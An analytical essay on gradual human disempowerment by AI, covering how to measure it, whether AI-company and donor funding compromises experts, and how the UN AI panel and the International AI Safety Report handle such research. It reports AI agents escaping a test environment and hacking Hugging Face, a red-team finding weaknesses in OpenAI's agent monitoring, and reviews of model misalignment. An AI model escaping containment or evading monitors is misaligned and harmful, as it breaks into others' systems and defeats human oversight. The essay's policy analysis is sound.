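Existing fieldwork shows why the extra evidence is necessary. According to EconoTimes, an MIT working group that studied more than 20 companies reported in April 2026 that workers were supervising automated systems more and operating processes by hand less, but it found no consistent change in the skills they needed. Supervising a machine can be a promotion, or it can mean pressing a button all day. In a paper that EconoTimes also describes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that prolonged automation may weaken the skills they need to supervise it.

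Field studies are slow, expensive and hard to compare with one another. They can also miss a group's loss of power, which matters a great deal for structural risk. Every lawyer in a city might honestly tell an interviewer that AI has made her more capable, even as the city's law firms come to need half as many lawyers. The lawyers as a group would then have less power over their employers, although each still controls her software. To detect this, researchers would need to combine interviews about how people use AI with data on how much institutions still depend on those people.

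### Measures designed for the purpose

Some researchers want to measure disempowerment directly. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud pointed to a Gradual Disempowerment Index, an initiative to define and track how much agency people are losing.

An index of lost human influence would have to combine losses in the economy, culture and the state, and the result would depend on the weight given to each. Suppose that people's influence over the economy falls from 80 to 70 on some scale while their influence over culture rises from 60 to 75. If the two count equally, the average rises from 70 to 72.5. If the economy counts double, the average falls from 73.3 to 71.7. The same data could therefore show a gain or a loss, and no experiment can determine which weights are right.

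The website *Tracking AI Influence* avoids this problem by listing indicators separately. However, it tracks AI's influence, and people's influence doesn't necessarily shrink by the same amount as AI's grows. For example, translation software that lets immigrants follow council meetings gives both AI and the immigrants a larger role in politics.

RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* takes a more mathematical approach, based on "decisive" coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to determine an outcome. In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members can carry a motion, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. If two members together take over all decisions, that pair becomes the only one. The model has an end state of this kind, in which one minimal coalition decides every question, and researchers could try to estimate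 how far a society is from it.

The model also includes AI systems that shape which options people get to consider. The five councillors may still vote freely, but if software has drawn up the shortlist, they can't choose what it left out. RAND recommends "agency evaluations" that would test for such effects, which ordinary tests of AI systems don't cover. This is the most precise of the proposals and comes closest to supplying a trigger level, but it is hard to apply outside a model because real organisations rarely record who could have stopped a decision.

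A speaker from Anthropic's Societal Impacts team proposed a more modest approach in the talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*. Researchers could measure when people hand control to AI agents, how fast their skills decay, and how easily they can take the work back. They could also test how many agents one person can supervise at a given speed before losing track. Such experiments would be fairly cheap. For example, a hospital could have its doctors read a set of scans without AI once a year, and a falling score would matter to people whether or not they think AI is dangerous.

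Measuring whether people can take work back also fits the theory better than measuring how much work they have handed over. An office that could return to human decisions within a week is in a different position from one that has dismissed everyone who knew how to make those decisions.

### Waiting for proof

Better measurement takes time that governments may not have. People who work on AI policy call this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts on early, weak evidence may ban something useful or protect people from a danger that doesn't exist, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened.

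Most slow harms involve a dilemma like this, but gradual disempowerment makes it worse because the loss of influence would weaken people's ability to respond. The strongest proof of disempowerment would be a failed attempt to reverse it. A government that learned too late about damage to the ozone layer could still close a factory, but if voters learn too late that their government no longer needs them, strikes and protests may no longer work.

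A good field study might also take two years from the first interview to publication. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in that time, and the study would describe people working with systems that nobody used any more. But institutions change more slowly than software. If they take roughly 15 to 20 years to lose the ability to recover, as in Sahoo's simulation, governments have time for several such studies.

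A partial solution is to agree which results will trigger action before the results are known. For example, a legislature could decide now that if caseworkers catch fewer than half of the planted errors two years in a row, the benefits office must send a fixed share of cases to people who have not seen the AI's recommendation. Politicians would need less proof to commit to this step because it is cheap and easy to undo. Setting the trigger in advance would also give them less opportunity to argue about definitions later, as economists now argue about how to define labour's share.

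An indicator that triggers action gives those who dislike the action a reason to manipulate it. If a law counted the decisions that people make, for example, a company could pay somebody to click "approve" and report that a person had decided. The rate at which people catch planted errors is harder to fake than a count of clicks, as long as the office doesn't know which cases contain them.

### Whether anyone needs the number

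The history of arms control suggests that experts can influence policy without an agreed indicator, since arms control strategists had only models. Researchers of structural risk have models too. A minister who is convinced that states treat people worse when they don't need them may be willing to act before any statistic changes.

Nuclear strategists had an easier audience than AI risk researchers do, because leaders already dreaded nuclear war. Satellites could also count the launchers, so those leaders needed no other measure of the danger. Many politicians do not yet fear the loss of human influence, and some may mistake it for progress, so models alone will probably persuade fewer of them.

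An indicator can be used to convince a government that a problem exists or to check whether people are following a rule, and the second use is much easier. If a law required judges to decide on prison sentences before seeing an AI system's advice, enforcing it would not require an index of human influence. An inspector could check the court's computer logs to see whether each judge recorded the sentence before opening the recommendation.

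## Whether money from AI companies and donors undermines the experts' authority

A minister who hears a warning about AI may reasonably ask who funded it. AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to study AI's effects, and they own most of the records of how people use it. Much of the charitable money for outside research comes from people who invested early in one of these companies.

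Medicine offers the best evidence that the question matters. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The sponsored trials were about as well run by the usual criteria, so the bias probably came from earlier choices, such as what to compare a drug with. If money distorts research on AI, it may do so similarly, through the choice of questions.

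### Salaries, grants, data and desks in Washington

A salary is the most direct financial tie between an expert and an AI company. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, although universities still led in highly cited papers. An employer can influence research without falsifying anything, by deciding that a question should be left to others, as Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind did with structural risk, for sensible reasons.

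Grants pay for much of the work outside the companies. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Another large donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021, as part of a $124 million investment that Tallinn led.

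These ties are about to grow. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and Olson expects its listing and OpenAI's to create the world's largest charitable organisations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* values the company's pledge at $48 billion. If the share price fell by a tenth, the pledge would lose $4.8 billion, more than 130 grants the size of Redwood's. Researchers hoping for such grants would have a reason to want Anthropic to do well, even if nobody at the company ever spoke to them.

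Researchers' dependence on AI companies for data and computing power is subtler than their dependence on funding, because they can refuse a grant but cannot replace a company's records. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of situational disempowerment, used about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped write it, had also worked on the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. To its credit, Anthropic allowed a study that was unflattering to its product. But another team could not check the result without asking Anthropic for the same conversations.

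Donors can also pay for experts to work inside government, which caused the most public of the disputes about money.

### The Horizon fellows

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a fellowship that would place people with technical training in Washington. Open Philanthropy listed fifteen people in the first class, who went to federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks to work on AI or biosecurity. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then took over the programme. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, had introduced the idea of structural risk with Dafoe in 2019.

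Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) made the Horizon fellowship controversial. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, was drafting a plan to make companies obtain a licence before working on advanced AI, and his Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay fellows' salaries.

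Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because the funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and its fellows might help write the rules for both. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was more concerned that the network's interest in human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the biggest companies.

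Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the funder or its grantees. He said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Zwetsloot said that Horizon had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions, and Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said that Heinrich's fellow always worked under senior staff.

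The denial about screening was slightly oversimplified. In August 2022 an Open Philanthropy document had said the programme would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it did not expect any particular worldview. Still, Congress ended that session without passing a licensing law, so the fellows evidently had less power than the headline suggested.

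The fellowship was also a small part of the spending. Politico mentioned grants of $55 million and $42 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and $15.5 million to RAND for work on AI and biosecurity. With the original fellowship grant, the total is about $115 million, and the fellowship's share is 2.5 percent. Think tanks probably gave the funder more influence than junior staff did. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, telling colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". Matheny had sat on Horizon's advisory board. RAND and CSET both said that funders had no say in their conclusions.

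This pattern fits Haas's account, in which members of an epistemic community often take government posts, but in his cases the government usually paid them. Zwetsloot said he hoped permanent in-house experts would make fellowships like his unnecessary.

The financial stake has changed most since 2023. Moskovitz promised Politico that any return on his Anthropic investment would go to philanthropy. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the stake was expected to be worth billions. The report also describes him as worried that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control. His promise is a good answer to anyone who thinks he wants to get richer, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, because a charity that spends the proceeds of Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic grows.

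### When the funder's ordinary business is the cause

Research on accidents usually suits an AI company, at least in the long run. If a researcher finds that a model deletes files without permission, the company can fix the model and sell a better one. Structural research may show that a better model wouldn't help. Suppose a study shows that towns lose influence over their councils once AI does most of the council's work. A more reliable product would make the problem worse because it would be easier to sell to other councils, so the remedy would be for the company to sell less or to sell something different.

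DuPont's scientists recommended giving up a product that brought in about 2 percent of the company's revenue, while a structural risk researcher at an AI company might have to recommend that the company give up its main product.

Donors who own AI shares are in a similar position, but if they give because they fear a catastrophe, they may also prefer researchers who share that fear. These pressures conflict, and they may distort researchers' choice of subject more than their level of alarm. A company can accept the claim that AI is extremely dangerous and that careful companies must build it, but it gains little from the claim that careful companies selling harmless products could still leave people powerless.

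The companies also hold the best evidence. A vendor could use its logs to measure how many seconds caseworkers in a benefits office spend on each recommendation, which is one of the most useful things to know about rubber-stamping. An outside researcher has to time the caseworkers in person, and people tend to read more carefully when they know someone is timing them.

### What METR saw and what the public may see

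METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has had more access to the companies than most outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had been working there since August. They spent eleven weeks on an assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

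The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that no outsider could have found. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the company's report was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers little indication that the estimate was so close to two.

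METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast, on a combined benchmark score, as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is highly uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and it got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

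Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, particularly to anyone worried about a race, but a company would give the same reason if the evidence were embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell the difference. However, METR kept the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

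Other reviews had different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from an internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, even though METR judged the company's case far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) could read OpenAI's code and interview about a dozen staff. They found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring of AI agents, but their full 61-page report stayed inside the company.

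Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points out that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

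The point about authority is correct and doesn't depend on social ties between the staff of METR and Anthropic. The effect of those ties is harder to assess. They might make METR's staff reluctant to embarrass people they know, but METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public.

For structural risk, the more serious limit is what METR looks for. Its assessments concern models that might deceive or sabotage, and research that speeds itself up. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary of METR's pilot assessment of four AI companies, lists "indirect undermining of human control" as outside its scope. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic could in principle study how customers hand decisions to Claude, but so far METR has used its access to study Claude and the people who build it.

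### The employees' letter and the charge of capture

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had better access than any evaluator but less independence. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all working at companies building frontier models, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. By the next day there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

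They published it a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Amodei signed the letter and OpenAI, as a company, backed its aims, so the letter was not a revolt. Mowshowitz reproduces OpenAI's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so they gave up little by signing. The letter is therefore weak evidence that they would accept the losses if every company did slow down.

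Critics see a worse problem, regulatory capture, in proposals from the companies' leaders. Capture happens when the firms that a rule is meant to restrain shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the law because it would burden smaller competitors more.

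Bass (2026) made the broadest version of this charge on social media, after Amodei proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside AI companies. He wrote that Moskovitz's foundation holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, a figure that is his own, and that it funds both the organisations that warn about AI and those that would police it. He argued that more alarm brings more regulation, which helps Anthropic, whose shares then fund more alarm. He also wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but METR has said it took no payment. His indirect argument, that evaluators rely on donors who rely on Anthropic, deserves to be checked against METR's accounts, donor by donor.

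His loop would also make any warning from a funded expert suspect, whether or not the danger existed. The ozone case shows why such suspicion is a poor guide to whether a danger is real. DuPont wanted rules that would bind its competitors and expected to profit from them, but CFCs were still destroying ozone.

Reading the proposals is a better way to look for capture. Levine argued in 2023 that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Whether they do depends entirely on where a law sets its threshold, which anyone can look up. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz criticised a leaked Anthropic draft for a federal law because it would have overridden so many state laws that passing nothing might have been as good. He wants strict AI rules himself, so Bass's suspicion of the whole field does not explain his objection.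 Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. In his defence, he listed decisions that had cost the company money, including support for California's AI safety law and strict filters against biological weapons.

Costly decisions like these show that Anthropic does not always choose the profitable option, but none of them limits how much AI it sells for ordinary work.

### How to tell whether funded experts follow the evidence

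Haas expected members of an epistemic community to leave the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, but experts who live on grants have a financial reason to stay. Criticising an AI company is not enough to show that they would leave, because the criticism may please a donor who fears AI. Publishing a finding that disappoints both an AI company and such a donor is more convincing evidence.

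METR has published some findings that AI companies or donors worried about AI might not have welcomed. METR (2026) reviewed a February report from Anthropic on whether its models could automate research, and did not think the report supported its conclusion. The staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". But METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would have left out the criticism, and it might have been tempted to leave out the agreement if it only wanted to please frightened donors. In 2025 METR had also reported that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, which was awkward for anyone who thought AI was about to transform research, whether they were selling it or warning about it.

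Structural risk researchers have not yet had an equivalent moment, but they could create one. A donor-funded team could promise to stop using the oil-state comparison in its talks and briefings if historians found that it did not hold. If the donor then funded the team again after an unwelcome answer, that would help the field's reputation more than any statement of principles.

Outsiders could also keep count if funders listed every study at the start. Suppose a donor pays for 20 studies and each has an even chance of supporting the donor's view. The chance that 18 or more would support it is

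(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 211 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02 percent.

A score like that could still come from honest research if the donor's view is correct, because the studies would then be more likely to support it. But it would give a minister reason to look closely at which questions the donor had chosen.

### Disclosure, public money and a right to data

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard and the most widely used. It is necessary because secrecy can itself cause concern. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told Politico he was troubled by how much of the Washington network was hidden. But disclosure works less well than one might expect. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive,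 they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should earn trust by showing their work, so that outsiders can form their own view from a report instead of relying on the evaluator's judgement. This would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies they assess. The redactions at Anthropic six weeks later show how much her proposal depends on the company's consent.

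Public money would make researchers less dependent on companies and their shareholders. In 2024 Britain's AI safety institute announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" AI safety, a category close to structural risk, with grants of up to £200,000. The total is less than a third of Redwood's single grant. Governments also have a stake in AI. Many want it to make their economies grow and their offices cheaper to run, and the theory of gradual disempowerment implies that a state may gain from needing its citizens less. A researcher who studies that possibility might be wise to have several funders with different interests.

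A legal right to data would help structural research more than any other safeguard. Companies can share data voluntarily, but with mixed results so far. In 2021 Facebook had to tell researchers that a dataset it had provided left out about half its American users, which spoiled months of work. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of a later study of Facebook and the 2020 US election, thought the researchers had done rigorous work but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

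The European Union has gone furthest in giving researchers a right to company data instead of leaving access to the company's discretion. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can demand internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The procedure began only in October 2025, and that December the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law was not designed for software that a benefits office uses to assess claims. A similar right for such software would need strict privacy rules because the logs contain claimants' personal details, but it would let researchers find out, without the vendor's permission, whether caseworkers read a recommendation before approving it.

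## How findings reach governments and what happens to them there

A researcher who proved that caseworkers approve an AI system's recommendations without reading them would still need someone in government to notice. Ministers rarely read research papers, so much depends on the people who summarise them. Two international groups now summarise research on AI: the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the team that writes the International AI Safety Report.

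### Forty experts and one objection

The UN General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025 by a resolution adopted without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when they see fit. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the panel can tell a government what a law would probably achieve but cannot recommend passing it.

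The UN secretary-general proposes the members after an open call, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Applicants and members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. UN employees cannot join, but people who work for AI companies can.

The agreement among governments ended in February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer reported that America's allies voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Ukraine abstained, complaining that the Russian member had close links with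 a state-owned bank.

Adler and Haas found that experts who convince only one government have no more international influence than that government has. The panel, by contrast, has the formal support of most of the world, but not of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Most of the other members are computer scientists or engineers. Their expertise is better suited to assessing what AI can do than to explaining why a state serves its citizens.

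### What the panel makes of power

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting. Governments discussed it in Geneva the following week, at the first of the UN's yearly Global Dialogues on AI Governance. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

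About two of the report's 39 pages of main text deal directly with concentrated power, and another two with the economy. The panel is firm about who controls AI. Private companies produced 91 percent of the notable models of 2025. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 percent. At several stages of the supply chain, such as AI chip design, one company has at least 80 percent of the world market.

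The UN scientific panel says only that concentrated AI "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". Its co-chairs went further in a message released with the report, which Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes: "Concentration of capability is becoming concentration of political power." A minister who read both might wonder whether the other 38 panel members would have endorsed the co-chairs' stronger claim.

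The panel makes part of the argument about gradual disempowerment without using that name. It observes that if AI shifts income from workers to a few companies, countries that rely on taxing labour may have trouble balancing their budgets. Kulveit and colleagues worry less about the budget than about whether the state would still have reason to serve its citizens. A tax on AI companies would solve the panel's problem but could give the state even less reason to serve them.

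The panel comes closest to the structural question in its list of things it cannot yet answer. It says researchers poorly understand how individuals' dealings with AI add up to effects on a whole society. They have snapshots, such as case studies and documented harms, but not what the panel calls the "cumulative trajectory". This describes the evidence fairly, and it gives structural risk researchers an opening, because a UN body has now told governments that this research is missing.

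Most of the remedies the panel discusses would widen access to AI. Poorer countries could get computing power, train more specialists, adapt openly available models to their languages and pool their resources. These measures would spread control of AI among more countries, which would be a real gain. But a country that runs its own AI can replace its officials with it, so wider access does little to keep institutions dependent on people. Two other suggestions are more useful for structural risk. The panel wants national statistics offices to get data from AI developers so that the offices can track jobs, wages and the distribution of income. It also wants inspectors to be able to measure human oversight, and warns that putting a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the result.

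The founding resolution also restricts the panel to civilian AI. This excludes the competition between nuclear powers that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to explain structural risk. It also splits the argument about the state, because the panel can study what happens when a government no longer needs its taxpayers but not what happens when it no longer needs soldiers.

Journalists then chose which findings to pass on. A Reuters story, published in The Express Tribune as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), led with the possibility of catastrophic harm. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) called concentration of power the panel's central worry. Both readings are defensible, since the report covers topics from crop forecasts to deepfakes. A minister who saw only the Reuters story would not have learned that the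 panel had discussed power.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders commissioned the other assessment at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who could comment on the text but not control it. Like the UN panel, the report makes no policy recommendations.

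People who disagree about structural risk worked together on the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. The writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment with four others; Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis; and Sayash Kapoor, who thinks AI is a normal technology. Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers, and Allan Dafoe was an informal reviewer. Kapoor, who had also contributed to the first edition, said in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that even laying out where such people disagree is helpful.

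The researchers therefore had access, and the subject got some space. The chapter on risks has 26 pages on malicious use, 13 on malfunctions and 12 on systemic risks, which Bengio and colleagues define as those resulting from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. This definition is close to structural risk but leaves out competition and incentives. Of the 12 pages on systemic risks, five are about jobs and seven are about human autonomy.

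Most of the evidence on autonomy concerns individuals. In one study, after three months of working with AI, clinicians were about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Bengio and colleagues present these results as evidence of risks to individual judgement. The results could equally be evidence about institutions, because a hospital whose doctors have lost the skill cannot easily stop using AI. Researchers of structural risk could explain that connection to ministers without running new experiments.

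The writers report no effect on overall employment so far, some signs of falling demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, and disagreement among economists about what comes next. Possible remedies include building AI that complements workers and pacing its deployment so that people have time to adapt. Pacing is the most structural of these, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. Retraining is the more familiar proposal, but studies of how well it works have had mixed results.

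Bengio and colleagues narrowed this edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. That division of labour is sensible, but a slow loss of human influence could come from ordinary software far from the frontier, such as a three-year-old model whose every recommendation a benefits office approves.

The two assessments are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. A minister who finds the same claim in both should therefore not count it as two independent confirmations.

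### Who is missing from the definition

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the UN panel's definition of AI and compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, described AI as working towards "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it dropped "human-defined". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also omits "human-defined", but says that AI systems are "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

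Salvaggio thinks this wording is a political choice that looks neutral. In his view, if a text describes AI as perceiving and acting by itself, readers will ask what it might do next and forget to ask who built it that way. He connects the wording with Bengio's warnings about AI systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect, and argues that such warnings advertise the companies' products.

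The charge is too strong for the report as a whole. The panel says that AI's persuasive power is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms decide what data to train on and when to release a model. Salvaggio himself quotes a sentence attributing harm to design and deployment decisions. But he is right to care about the definition, because lawmakers copy definitions. Much of the OECD's 2023 wording was in European law within a year.

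His criticism is also a useful warning to people who study structural risk. They argue that a harm may have no single culprit, and an AI company could easily use that argument as an excuse. To change the pressures behind such a harm, governments need to know which companies, investors and ministries create them.

### The breach that got a quick answer

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Haas's theory, a shock like this leads officials to look for experts. The employees' open letter about pacing AI followed a week later. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

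The UN panel released its first thematic brief, on the breach, on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel concluded that stopping the agents involved did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

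The brief took two months, whereas UN delegates took nine years to ask for a detailed study of space debris. The AI panel was faster partly because it can choose its own subjects without waiting for governments to agree, and partly because the breach had a date, a victim and two companies that published accounts of it. Gradual disempowerment has none of these, so it is hard to say what would prompt a brief on it.

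Gradual disempowerment would also not count as a loss of control in the panel's sense, which is a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Officials in a gradually disempowered country might be able to switch off any system they liked, but they would leave it running because it was cheaper than the alternative or because nobody remembered how to do the work.

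The practical options have the same bias towards sudden events. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. One is incident reporting, which works well for sudden failures such as crashes, but a council that hands over its planning decisions to AI one by one never has an incident to report. A better model for slow harms might be the cancer registry, where doctors record every ordinary case and a pattern becomes visible only when someone adds them up.

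Structural risk researchers could still use the breach, as space scientists used the crash of a Soviet satellite to draw attention to debris. The panel's press release describes the immediate lesson as a neglect of basic cybersecurity. Structural researchers would also ask why people neglected it, as in the case of the Uber crash. The reason might be simple carelessness, but if people were rushing to keep up with competitors, a better checklist would not be enough.

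The panel can also look beyond emergencies, and has mentioned possible briefs on child safety, the environment, financial markets, and legal and judicial systems. A brief on legal and judicial systems would be a natural place to examine whether judges still make up their own minds when an AI system advises them.

### Climate change had the number and the consensus

Climate scientists had almost everything that structural risk researchers lack. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million. It now contains more than 420. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and its reports reflect one of the strongest consensuses in science. Yet annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

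The main reason is probably that fossil fuels were useful to nearly everyone. Cutting their use imposed immediate costs, while most of the benefits would come decades later and partly in other countries. AI used in ordinary offices has a similar appeal. But AI is more like CFCs in that a few companies control the supply, so a government that wanted to slow its spread could start with them.

Haas also blamed the design of the climate panel, arguing in *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004) that governments had kept too much control over it. In his view, experts are more persuasive if they reach agreement away from politics before taking it to officials. Governments should therefore pay for the work without choosing the scientists or negotiating the findings. He wanted panels to produce "usable knowledge", which is accurate and in a form that politicians can act on.

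| | Climate panel | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects them | The secretary-general proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints it | The chair leads the writing team, and governments nominate advisers |
| Who controls the text | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | The members | The writing team, after outside comments |
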